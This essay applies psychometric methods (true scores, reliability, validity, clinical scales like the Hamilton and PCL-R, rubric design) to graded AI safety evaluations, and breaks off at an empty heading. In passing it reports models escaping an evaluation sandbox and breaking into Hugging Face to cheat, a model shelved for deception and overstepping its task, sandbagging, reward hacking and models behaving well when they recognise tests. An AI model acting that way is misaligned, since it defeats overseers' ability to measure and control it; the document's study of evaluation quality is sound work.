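# Psychometric standards for graded AI safety evaluations

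## Graded safety evaluations and the basic ideas of measurement

In a graded safety evaluation, an AI system carries out a set of tasks, and a person or a language model reads what it did and scores the result against written rules. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations to find out whether a system could help someone cause serious harm, and whether it tends to deceive its users or overstep its instructions. The scores inform decisions about release and safeguards.

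Medicine and psychology have relied on scores like these for much longer. A psychiatrist who uses the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which Max Hamilton published in 1960, interviews a patient, rates 17 symptoms and adds up the ratings. A low enough total counts as remission. Nobody can check the total by observing depression directly. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure attributes such as ability, mood and personality, examines when people should trust such a total. Its methods may also help AI evaluators, although AI systems violate some of the assumptions behind them.

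### From a task to a decision

In September 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra with a system card, a document describing the developer's safety tests of the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Broken Search Tool" among its checks for deception of users. An invented test on the same theme is enough to show how such a test works.

Suppose an evaluation has forty scenarios in which a user asks a question that needs fresh information and the search tool returns only errors. Each scenario is an item, meaning one task, question or scenario that receives a score. The evaluated model (the AI system under test) answers all forty. A rater, who can be a person or a language model (a model grader), scores each answer using a rubric, the written rules for turning a response into a score. The rubric gives 0 when the model tells the user plainly that the search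 failed, 1 when it answers vaguely without mentioning the failure, and 2 when it presents invented findings as search results. The item scores add up to a total between 0 and 80, and higher totals are worse. The developer compares the total with a cut score, the value at which the decision changes. If the cut score is 18, a model that scores 18 or above stays in the laboratory for more work.

Each step in this chain could have been done differently. A model that fabricates nine times and is candid the other 31 times scores 18, as does a model that is vague 18 times and never fabricates. A user probably would not consider the two models equal. Psychometricians call the attribute that a score is meant to measure the construct. Here the construct is a tendency to deceive, and adding up the grades does not by itself guarantee that the total measures it.

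Developers tie real evaluations to decisions in much the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups tests of biological, cyber and self-improvement abilities by the threshold they help assess, "High" or "Critical". *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, describes similar "evaluation gates" at Anthropic, where test results determine whether work on a more powerful model may go ahead.

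### Best performance and typical behaviour

A dangerous capability evaluation tests how much a model can contribute to serious harm when it tries. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has several options. Psychologists make the same distinction between a school examination, which requires pupils to do their best, and a personality questionnaire, which is useful only if people describe themselves as they usually are.

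Capability evaluators want the model's best performance because someone who means harm can spend weeks rephrasing a request, can connect the model to other software, and may need to succeed only once. An average over half-hearted attempts would understate what that person could get. As Grey and Segerie describe, evaluators therefore push for an upper bound by supplying tools, adding scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps), training the model further on the task, or sampling many answers and looking at the whole range. A success proves that the model has the capability, but even with these methods, a failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt or that the model was sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

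How much a success matters depends on who is using the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. On this view, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it removes an obstacle for a particular actor. For example, a novice without materials or a laboratory still cannot proceed after receiving excellent advice.

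Propensity evaluations instead measure what a model does unasked during ordinary work. To test for deception, the evaluator sets up a situation with an honest option and a dishonest one, and counts how often the model chooses each. Pressing the model to deceive and grading the result would measure how well it lies, but not whether it lies unasked.

OpenAI built one such test after an incident in July 2026, when models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its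 discussion of the limits of this work, noting that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The two kinds of result can move in opposite directions, as they did for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. People expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, above all at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release over safety concerns from internal testing (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of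 deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back.

Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own assessment that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. It was also the first model rated High for AI self-improvement that OpenAI released to the public. In response to these ratings, OpenAI added its strongest safeguards so far. Alarming capability scores therefore led to extra protection, while poor alignment scores (alignment tests are largely propensity evaluations) kept another model off the market. Two cases don't establish a rule, but the pattern makes some sense, because a filter can stop a stranger from misusing a capable model, while it is much less clear what safeguard would work for a model that misreports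 its own work.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its duty seriously but objects that a private company should not make the decision. Whoever makes it needs to know how far from the bar a score could land by chance.

### True scores and error

The oldest formal answer goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. Classical test theory splits every observed score X into two parts:

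X = T + E

T, the true score, is the average that a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the test, with fresh items and fresh raters of the same kind each time. E is the error, meaning whatever pushed the score up or down on this occasion. For a language model, that includes the partly random way in which it picks its words, the particular scenarios that ended up in the test, and a rater who happened to be strict. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and have no connection with the true scores. It follows that the variances add:

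Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Take four models that have gone through the broken-search test, and suppose for a moment that their true scores are known.

| Model | True score | Error | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +3 | 15 |
| B | 12 | −3 | 9 |
| C | 20 | +3 | 23 |
| D | 20 | −3 | 17 |

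The true scores all lie 4 points from their mean of 16, so their variance is 16. The errors have a variance of 9. The observed scores have a variance of 25, the sum of the two, and the reliability is 16/25, or 0.64. With the cut score of 18, the developer holds back model C and releases model D, even though both have the same tendency to deceive.

Outside a worked example nobody can see T or E. Evaluators can still estimate reliability by running the test twice. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the only thing the two sets of scores share is T, and the correlation between them equals the reliability. The typical size of an error then follows from the spread of the observed scores, here a standard deviation of 5:

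5 × √(1 − 0.64) = 3 points

If errors are roughly normally distributed, a band of two standard errors either side of model D's score of 17 runs from 11 to 23. The cut score of 18 is well inside that band, so a developer who saw the band as well as the score would have reason to test D again before releasing it.

Reliability depends on both the test and the group taking it. If four models with true scores of 15, 15, 17 and 17 take the same test, with the same errors, the variance of the true scores drops to 1 and reliability falls to 1/10. The test is as precise as before, but the models are too alike for it to tell them apart. Adding one old, very dishonest model to the group would raise the reliability without improving decisions about models that score near 18.

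Capability evaluations fit the theory less well, because T is an average and the evaluator wants to find a maximum. Evaluators usually deal with this by defining the test conditions as the best prompts, tools and scaffolding available, and letting T be the average under those conditions. T then depends heavily on the choice of set-up. Grey and Segerie note that seemingly trivial changes in the format of a prompt can alter performance, and CSIS adds that tools, time and the user's expertise can too. If the set-up is mediocre, a hundred repetitions will give a very precise estimate of the average under that set-up, but the estimate will be too low as a measure of the maximum.

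### Agreement on the wrong thing

The name "true score" is misleading, because T is the long-run average on this test under this rubric, and the rubric may measure something other than what the test is meant to measure. Suppose that two raters of the broken-search answers agree to replace the three-point rubric with a shortcut, giving 0 to any answer that contains an apology and 2 to any other. One model apologizes for the delay and then invents five search results, and both raters give it 0. They agree on every answer in the set, so any agreement statistic will be perfect. A rerun with fresh scenarios might well give nearly the same totals, even though the scores measure only politeness.

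The fault lies in validity, which is how far evidence supports the interpretation and use of a score. Reliability limits validity, since a score that is mostly noise cannot track anything, but a highly reliable score can still lack validity. Validity is also specific to a particular claim. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage procedure. Scores for written protocols may be good evidence about who can write a protocol, but they are much weaker evidence about who could carry one out.

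AI systems can find the shortcut themselves, which is rarer among patients. In its guidance on evaluations by outside parties, OpenAI asks evaluators to explain how they checked for reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in the task or the scorer to get credit without showing the behaviour under test. It also asks about refusals. A model that declines every hazardous question will score zero every time it takes a capability test, but those scores don't show what it knows. In the July incident, the models broke into Hugging Face and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The case was unusual because the break-in was itself excellent evidence of cyber skill, even though the models' answers would have been poor evidence of it.

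### Patients and models as test-takers

A depression scale and a graded safety evaluation both try to measure an attribute that nobody can observe. Both depend on someone's judgement of what they see, and on both a few points near the cut-off can change what happens next. These similarities are a fair reason to expect that the steps for validating a clinical scale, from wording its items to checking it against outside evidence, can help in validating safety evaluations.

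A team validating a depression scale can recruit several hundred unrelated patients, but an AI evaluator has perhaps a dozen current models, many of them related. Gangwar notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, later that month. If one of them picked up a habit in training that happens to produce misleading scores on the rubric, the others may well have it too, so three related models provide less evidence than three unrelated ones would. Models are also replaced quickly, so evidence that a safety test worked on September's models may already be out of date for November's, whereas clinicians still use Hamilton's scale after more than sixty years.

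On one point AI evaluators are better off. They can put the same model through the same scenario a hundred times from an identical starting state, with no fatigue and no memory of the earlier rounds, and so measure directly a part of the error that clinicians have to infer. (A hundred runs of one model are still only one test-taker.)

The hardest difference to handle is that the model may recognise the test. Patients also slant their answers, for instance when a disability payment depends on the result. OpenAI researchers write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and concludes that a new model with the same alignment scores as the old one is probably less aligned.

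Classical test theory offers little protection against a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. The model does so on every run, so the distortion enters the true score T rather than the error E, and the reliability coefficient can still be very high. Detecting the distortion requires evidence from outside the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed evaluations with adversarial audits and with monitoring of models during training and in actual use.

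## How clinical rating scales are built and validated

Developers of clinical scales routinely look for evidence outside the test, but they do a lot of checking first. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) divides the work into three phases and nine steps, from writing items to evaluating the finished scale. The order matters because a fault at an early step can undermine all the later ones.

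### Items, experts and raters

Developers first write down what the scale is for. A depression scale might measure severity in people already diagnosed, or it might identify depressed people in the general population, and a scale that does one well may do the other badly. At this stage, developers draw on earlier scales, theories of the illness, and interviews with patients and clinicians. If two clinicians disagree about whether the definition includes anxiety, it needs more work before anyone writes an item.

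Developers then write more items than they expect to keep. Each item should cover one symptom, with grades that run from less of it to more. Hamilton's item on guilt breaks this rule. It scores self-reproach as 1, brooding over past errors as 2, believing that the illness is a punishment as 3, and hearing accusing voices as 4. A patient who hears voices is probably more ill than one who broods, but does not necessarily feel more guilt. A developer who noticed this would split the item or rewrite its upper grades.

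Next, a panel of experts rates how relevant each item is and lists anything missing. This checks content validity, or how well the items cover the construct. A common rule is to rewrite or drop any item that fewer than about 78% of the panel consider relevant. Experts can overlook wording that confuses other people, so *The Family Involvement in Care Questionnaire*, which followed Boateng's steps, also planned interviews in which the intended respondents think aloud as they answer.

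If a clinician fills in the scale, the developers also have to train raters. Trainees score recorded interviews or case files that experienced raters have already scored, and the developers compare the results item by item. If one trainee's scores differ from the experienced raters', that trainee needs more practice, but if all the trainees score the same item wrongly, its description is probably at fault. In one study of the Hamilton scale, only nine items reached adequate agreement under the ordinary instructions, whereas all the items did when raters followed an interview guide. Guides don't always help that much; another one raised the items' average test-retest reliability to only 0.54.

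In the pilot, a few hundred patients take the draft scale. The developers look at how often each grade occurs and how strongly each item correlates with the sum of the others. An item on which nearly everybody scores 0 adds length but little information, and one that correlates below about 0.20 with the rest is probably measuring something else. Both usually go. (A safety evaluator might want to keep an item that almost no model fails, if a single failure would be a disaster.)

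### Factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha

A total score is easy to interpret only if the items belong together. Factor analysis tests this by looking for a small number of unobserved variables, or factors, that could explain the correlations among the items. With one factor, a patient's score on item j is

x_j = λ_j F + e_j

Here F is the factor, intended to represent depression, λ_j is the item's loading, or how strongly the item depends on F, and e_j is the part of x_j specific to that item. If x_j and F both have a variance of 1 and the e's are unrelated to F and to each other, the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings. Items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.40. If the observed correlations differ greatly from these products, one factor is not enough to explain them.

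Developers use exploratory factor analysis to estimate how many factors there are, and confirmatory factor analysis to test a structure they specified beforehand, preferably on new patients. They consider removing any item that loads below about 0.40 on its factor. If they expected one factor but find two, they can report two scores or cut the items that belong to the unwanted factor.

The developers also want to know how closely the items agree with one another, a property known as internal consistency. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach described in 1951. For k items,

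α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

When the items rise and fall together, the variance of the total score is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, the two are equal and alpha is 0. Alpha estimates reliability from a single sitting, on the assumption that each item is a small test of the same thing. Many researchers take 0.70 as the minimum acceptable value.

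People often read a high alpha as proof that a scale measures one thing, which it isn't. Imagine ten items, each with a variance of 1, five of them about sleep and five about guilt. Items on the same subject correlate at 0.6, and items on different subjects don't correlate at all. The item variances add up to 10. The total has a variance of 34, which is that 10 plus 2 × 0.6 for each of the 20 correlated pairs, so

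α = 10/9 × (1 − 10/34) = 0.78

The scale passes, although its total mixes two unrelated things. A factor analysis of the same data would give two clear factors. A clinician can also inflate alpha by letting an overall impression of a patient influence every rating, which makes the items look more consistent than the symptoms are.

Developers estimate inter-rater and test-retest reliability separately. For the first, two raters score the same patients. For the second, the same patients are tested again before treatment has had time to work. Each produces an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in the ratings that comes from differences between patients. If raters agree on a recorded interview but not when each conducts their own, the scale's questions need to be more standardized.

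### Comparing a scale with other measures

Patients then complete other measures alongside the new one. A depression scale should correlate well with other measures of depression (convergent validity) and less well with measures of other traits, such as anxiety (discriminant validity). In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) showed how to examine both at once. They pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method. A depression questionnaire score depends partly on how depressed people are and partly on how they tend to fill in questionnaires. Separating the two requires measuring at least two traits with at least two methods.

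The correlations below are part of an artificial example from their paper. The labels are new.

| | Depression, interview | Anxiety, interview | Depression, questionnaire | Anxiety, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, interview | (0.89) | | | |
| Anxiety, interview | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| Depression, questionnaire | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| Anxiety, questionnaire | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

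The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The two values of 0.57 are correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait. They are well above zero, as they need to be, and they exceed the values of 0.22, where both the trait and the method differ. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which is a harder requirement. The interview narrowly meets it, with 0.57 against 0.51. The questionnaire fails because its depression score correlates more strongly with its own anxiety score (0.68) than with a clinician's rating of depression (0.57). Its developers would have to reword it or try another format. With three or more traits, Campbell and Fiske also wanted the pattern of correlations among the traits to be similar across methods.

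Real matrices were often much worse. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, nearly as high as the reliability of either rating. The ratings correlated with word-association tests of the same traits at only 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. The children were probably rating something closer to their general liking for each classmate than to separate traits.

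A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with a measure of something else. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but they correlated with matching parts of a test of general mental ability at 0.31 to 0.48. This left little reason to think that the social intelligence it measured was a separate ability.

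### Prediction, cut-offs and revision

A follow-up study tests whether scores predict later events such as relapse, response to treatment or violence. If the scores predict these events no better than a person's age and history do, the developers have to find better items or make weaker claims about the scale.

Developers set cut-offs by comparing scores with an independent diagnosis and weighing missed cases against false alarms. If a cut-off misses too many cases in a new group of patients, they move it. Even published cut-offs can vary between studies. *Rapid improvement of psychiatric stigmata after IFN-free treatment in HCV patients*, a study of people with hepatitis C, defines moderate depression as 17 to 23 points on the Hamilton scale. *Avoidant Personality Traits and Avoidant Coping in Cognitive–Behavioral Therapy*, a 2026 analysis of a psychotherapy trial, starts the moderate range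 at 14, so a patient with 15 points is mildly depressed by the first study's cut-offs and moderately depressed by the second's.

Developers may revise the scale in response to any of these results, and they then need to test the revised version on a new sample of patients. If they drop the weakest items and recalculate everything on the same patients, the scale will look better than it is, because some of those items were weak only by chance.

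An international group of researchers turned much of this into COSMIN, a set of guidelines for judging health measurement instruments and the studies behind them. Reviewers who follow COSMIN give priority to content validity, since no statistic can make up for symptoms the scale leaves out. They accept a good alpha as evidence only if there is also evidence that the items form a single dimension, a requirement the sleep-and-guilt scale above would fail. They also rate each study by its worst feature, so a large sample does not compensate for the wrong analysis.

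The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from three American professional associations, sorts validity evidence by source: the test's content, its internal structure, its relations with other variables, the consequences of using it, and "response processes", meaning how test-takers and raters arrive at their answers and scores. Evaluators could easily neglect this last source. Asking the two raters in the broken-search example how they reached their scores would have revealed the apology shortcut.

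### What makes a score valid

The *Standards* tie validity to the interpretation and use of scores, but psychologists have spent some seventy years arguing about what validity is.

Testers in the early twentieth century often validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, such as later job performance. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed a way to validate tests of attributes that have no adequate criterion, by placing the construct in a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable events. Depression, for example, should disturb sleep, become more common after bereavement and lift with effective treatment. Each successful prediction supports both the test and the theory. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. Campbell and Fiske added the requirement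 that a test not correlate too strongly with tests of other constructs.

Forty years after Cronbach and Meehl, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* rejected the treatment of content, criterion and construct validity as separate and interchangeable. Messick wanted a single concept that also covered the social consequences of using the scores. In his view, a bad consequence counts against validity only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement, such as leaving out part of the construct or including something irrelevant. For example, an effective antidepressant might upset patients' stomachs, which would keep their Hamilton totals high and lead the manufacturer to abandon the drug. Messick would count that against the validity of the score.

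In a 2006 chapter titled *Validation*, Michael Kane treated validating a test as checking an argument. The tester writes out every inference that leads from the response to the decision, then looks for evidence on the doubtful ones. For example, a clinician might end weekly visits because a patient scored 6 on the Hamilton scale. That decision assumes that the rater applied the rubric properly, that another rater on another day would have given about the same total, that the total reflects how the patient feels outside the clinic, and that patients with such low totals can manage without weekly visits.

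*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that the discussion of validity had become too complicated, and proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations may be evidence of this causal link, but they don't make a test valid. A scale that measured anxiety might correlate with depression scales and even predict relapse without being a valid measure of depression. On this view, whether people should use an accurate test is an ethical question, separate from validity, whereas Kane would include the test's use in the argument that needs checking.

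The theories also differ on how to treat scores that add up different problems. The psychiatrist Bernard Carroll, in a letter titled *Why the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale Endures*, defended the scale as an index of a patient's burden of illness and not a measure of some "metaphysical construct". If he is right, insomnia, guilt and weight loss may all add to that burden without sharing a single cause. Borsboom and colleagues would not count such a total as a valid measurement of one attribute. Kane could accept it if nobody claimed more for it than an index can support. A safety score might likewise be a useful count of the bad things a model did, even if no single trait of "deceptiveness" produced them all.

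### The Hamilton scale under review

Carroll was responding to Michael Bagby and three colleagues, who reviewed 70 studies of the Hamilton scale in 2004 and concluded that psychiatry should retire it. By then the scale had been the standard outcome measure in antidepressant trials for over forty years.

The scale's reliability is good overall but varies widely between studies. *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors* cites a meta-analysis with an alpha of 0.79 and an ICC between raters of 0.94. In the studies Bagby's team collected, alpha ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 and the ICC from 0.46 to 0.99.

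A scale's total score can also be reliable when some of its items are not. One study with a structured interview found an overall ICC of 0.92, yet two trained psychiatrists differed on restlessness at least 20% of the time, and other trained raters disagreed with the psychiatrists about loss of libido 90% of the time. Errors on separate items partly cancel out when a rater adds up the scores, so such ratings are adequate for comparing totals but not for identifying which symptoms a drug relieved.

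The Hamilton scale's factor structure was the bigger problem. Fifteen studies had reported factor analyses, covering 17 samples, and the number of factors ranged from two to eight. The insomnia items grouped together in 13 data sets, but depressed mood, guilt and suicidal thoughts, which most people would consider central to depression, did so in only six. The three insomnia items can contribute up to six points, so a drug that only helps people sleep can noticeably lower the total. The items are also weighted oddly, since severe slowing of movement and speech can add four points and equally severe agitation only two. Hamilton never justified this as a difference in importance.

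Bagby's team also thought the scale's content was out of date. It has an item for loss of insight but none for poor concentration and none that directly covers feelings of worthlessness, though both of these symptoms were in the official American definition of depression at the time.

Corruble and Hardy, in another letter with the same title as Carroll's, called the scale a victim of its own success because researchers had used it on patients for whom Hamilton never intended it. Bagby, in *Dr. Bagby and Colleagues Reply*, answered that the factor structure was no more stable in studies that included only depressed patients. He also denied having called the scale invalid. The review had found its correlations with other measures and its sensitivity to treatment adequate, but its content and factor structure poor. That is a fair reading of the evidence, and it suggests that a yes-or-no verdict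 on a scale's validity can hide as much as a single reliability figure does.

Bagby's best argument was that shorter versions of the scale work better than the full one. *Psychometric evaluation of the Major Depression Inventory (MDI) as depression severity scale* describes how researchers made one short version by comparing the items with experienced psychiatrists' overall judgements of severity. They kept six items, including depressed mood, guilt, and work and interests. In a meta-analysis of eight fluoxetine studies with 1,658 patients, short versions of this kind detected change better than the full 17 items did. Another study suggested that a trial using a short version could recruit a third fewer patients without losing statistical power. If so, the extra items make the total a worse measure and make trials more expensive.

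The Hamilton scale remained in use despite these criticisms. "Everyone knows there's a problem with the Hamilton Depression scale, but what's better?" Bagby asked in an interview with the American Psychiatric Association's newspaper. A new scale would also make it harder to compare new trials with old ones. The 2026 psychotherapy analysis uses the Hamilton scale as its primary measure of depression and cites Bagby's review in support of the scale's reliability and validity. The citation is accurate but incomplete, because it doesn't indicate that the reviewers wanted the scale retired.

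### The Psychopathy Checklist and the side that pays

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed, has different problems. A rater interviews an offender, reads the records and scores 20 traits and behaviours, such as lack of remorse, from 0 to 2. The total runs from 0 to 40, and 30 is the conventional threshold for psychopathy. American courts hear these scores when deciding whether to detain a sex offender after his sentence ends, and sometimes when deciding whether to impose the death penalty.

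In research, the checklist has high inter-rater reliability. Its manual reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.86 for a single rater, from pooled data on nearly 4,900 male offenders. In *Psychopathic traits and offender characteristics*, a Finnish study, raters reached 0.90 on 20 case reports after a workshop and several practice sessions.

Practising evaluators agree less closely. In *Reliability of Risk Assessment Measures Used in Sexually Violent Predator Proceedings*, Miller, Otto and colleagues found an ICC of 0.60 for the checklist and 0.78 for the Static-99, a more mechanical tool that relies on an offender's record. Palo Alto University's *PCL-R Demonstrates Inadequate Field Reliability and Validity* describes a study of 74 people who had scores from both a prison and a hospital, where the ICC was only 0.42. The lower agreement is partly to be expected, because evaluators in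 the field hold separate interviews, often months apart, and may see different records.

But in court, the state's experts tended to give higher scores than the defence's experts. In 23 Texas trials in which both sides reported a score, the state's experts gave an average of 25.9 and the defence's experts 18.0, although they had essentially the same case files. In eight of the trials, the state's expert put a man at 30 or above while the defence's expert put him below, and the reverse never happened. Trial records can't rule out the possibility that lawyers chose experts who already leaned their way.

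Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this in an experiment, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on the checklist and the Static-99 in return for paid scoring later. When 108 of them came back, a lawyer met each one for about 15 minutes, claiming to work for the prosecution or the defence depending on the expert's assigned group. The experts then all scored the same main case files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, only four participants guessed the truth.

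On the three main cases, the prosecution experts' average checklist score was about three points higher than the defence experts'. The largest effect in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would, and in 29% of pairs the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Measurement error alone would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. The Static-99 showed a similar but smaller difference between the two groups.

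The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed the bias. The experiment had no neutral group, so nobody can say which side was more biased. Still, this kind of error is worse than random error, because averaging ten experts from each side would remove most of the random error but leave the gap between the sides. The experts mostly couldn't see the bias in themselves. When the researchers later sent them their results, they tended to think the vulnerable experts were people unlike them, with older experts blaming younger ones and vice versa.

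Hare and his allies have defended the checklist. Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk*, pooled 15 field studies and got an ICC of 0.70, with 0.83 in Canada and 0.65 in the United States. Hare, a co-author, discloses that he receives royalties from the checklist. They blame poor training, inconsistent information and adversarial courts for the disagreement between evaluators, and say these problems affect other instruments too. A study of 558 offenders, described in Palo Alto University's *Evaluator Differences in PCL-R Scores Suggest Need for Training*, supports their point about training, since evaluators who had attended a workshop differed less from one another. But the scores of Murrie's participants drifted even though they had finished their training only weeks before.

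DeMatteo, Hart, Heilbrun and other experts argued in *Statement of Concerned Experts on the Use of the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised* that the checklist cannot predict serious violence in prison precisely enough to inform a death sentence. Olver and colleagues replied that checklist scores are linked to prison violence, and estimated that prisoners who commit physical violence score almost three points higher than those who do not. Being hired by the prosecution instead of the defence can shift an evaluator's scores by three points, about as much as the difference the checklist is supposed to detect.

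Both instruments have faults despite being among the most popular and most thoroughly studied in their fields, so wide use is poor evidence that a scale works. The methods in this section are still worth borrowing, because researchers used them to find those faults. A company that pays people to grade its own AI models may be putting them under the same pressure as Murrie's experts. It could repeat his experiment cheaply by giving raters identical transcripts and telling half of them that the model belongs to a competitor.

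## Writing tasks and scoring rubrics, and faults found in published ones

Before raters can grade an answer, someone has to write the task, decide what earns points, and choose how to combine the points into a score. These choices can determine which of two models looks more capable, even if the raters make no mistakes.

### Four rubrics for the same answer

A task might ask a model to explain how to measure the blue dye in a sports drink. The usual instrument is a spectrophotometer, which passes light of a chosen colour through a liquid and measures how much the liquid absorbs. A student zeroes the instrument with plain water, measures several dye solutions of known concentration, dilutes the drink until its reading falls within their range, and reads its concentration off a line fitted to the known solutions.

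One model writes two well-organized pages that cover everything from labelling the tubes to cleaning up, but it tells the student to use blue light. Blue dye looks blue because it lets blue light through, so every reading will be close to zero and the measurement will fail. Another model writes five terse lines. It leaves out the labels, the repeat readings and other useful advice, but a student who follows it will get roughly the right answer. Raters might score the two answers like this:

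| Rubric | Polished answer | Terse answer |
|---|---|---|
| One holistic scale, 1 to 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Completeness, clarity and accuracy, 1 to 4 each | 4, 4, 2 | 2, 2, 4 |
| Checklist of ten required elements | 9 | 5 |
| Critical failures, out of four possible | 1 | 0 |

On a holistic scale, the rater reads the whole answer and picks one grade. This is quick, and it lets an expert penalize mistakes that nobody foresaw. But the rater has to decide on the spot how much each mistake matters, and nobody else can work out from a grade of 4 what the rater decided.

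Separate scales make that decision visible. In early 2026, Anthropic used two when experts tried to get dangerous help from its model Claude Mythos Preview. The experts rated uplift (how much the model added) from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3. Experts can produce a feasible plan without any help, so Anthropic relied mainly on the uplift ratings. On a single scale, a good plan might have counted against the model even if it came entirely from the expert.

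With a checklist, the rater only has to decide whether each element is present. *Biorisk-gym* (Dalal, Kasarla and Laino, 2026) recommends breaking broad judgements into narrow questions of this kind because model graders answer them more reliably. It also notes that the evaluation will miss any failure that isn't on the list.

A count of critical failures suits long procedures, where one bad step can ruin everything. But the count is hard to interpret because the experiment works only when it reaches zero, so going from four critical failures to three doesn't help the student. Whether a failure is critical also depends on the reader's experience. An experienced chemist would notice the near-zero readings and change the light, but a beginner might not.

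The polished answer ranks first on every rubric except the count of critical failures. That count is the only one of the four rubrics that ranks the answers correctly if the construct is the ability to help a student get a correct measurement, but the checklist is better if the construct is teaching good laboratory habits.

### Choosing the right elements

A checklist is useful only if it contains the right elements, which is a question of content validity. Experts typically rate each element's relevance from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant), and the element's content validity index is the share of them who choose 3 or 4. Suppose six chemistry teachers rate four possible elements of the dye checklist, with a correct measurement as the goal:

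| Element | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Right colour of light | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Zeroing with plain water | 4, 3, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Repeat readings | 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Numbered headings | 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 3 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

Repeat readings pass the usual 78% rule, but numbered headings fail it. The four elements average 0.79, below the minimum of 0.90 that developers often want for a whole scale. Dropping the headings raises the average to 0.94.

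The size of the panel matters, because a perfect 1.00 from three experts is no better evidence of relevance than 0.83 from six. If experts voted by tossing coins, all three members of a three-person panel would call an element relevant one time in eight, and at least five members of a six-person panel would do so about one time in nine.

The panel also has to list what is missing, and the gaps can be large. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 questions from public benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) with a list of capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned hallucination and 31% concerned reliable performance. No questions concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers' own evaluations cover some of these capabilities. OpenAI, for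 example, tests for self-improvement.

Panels are harder to recruit in biosecurity because, as Dalal and colleagues note, few qualified experts are available. A detailed rubric is also dangerous because it effectively lists what an attacker should look for. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep such rubrics private, but outsiders then can't find the mistakes in them.

### Adding, averaging and multiplying

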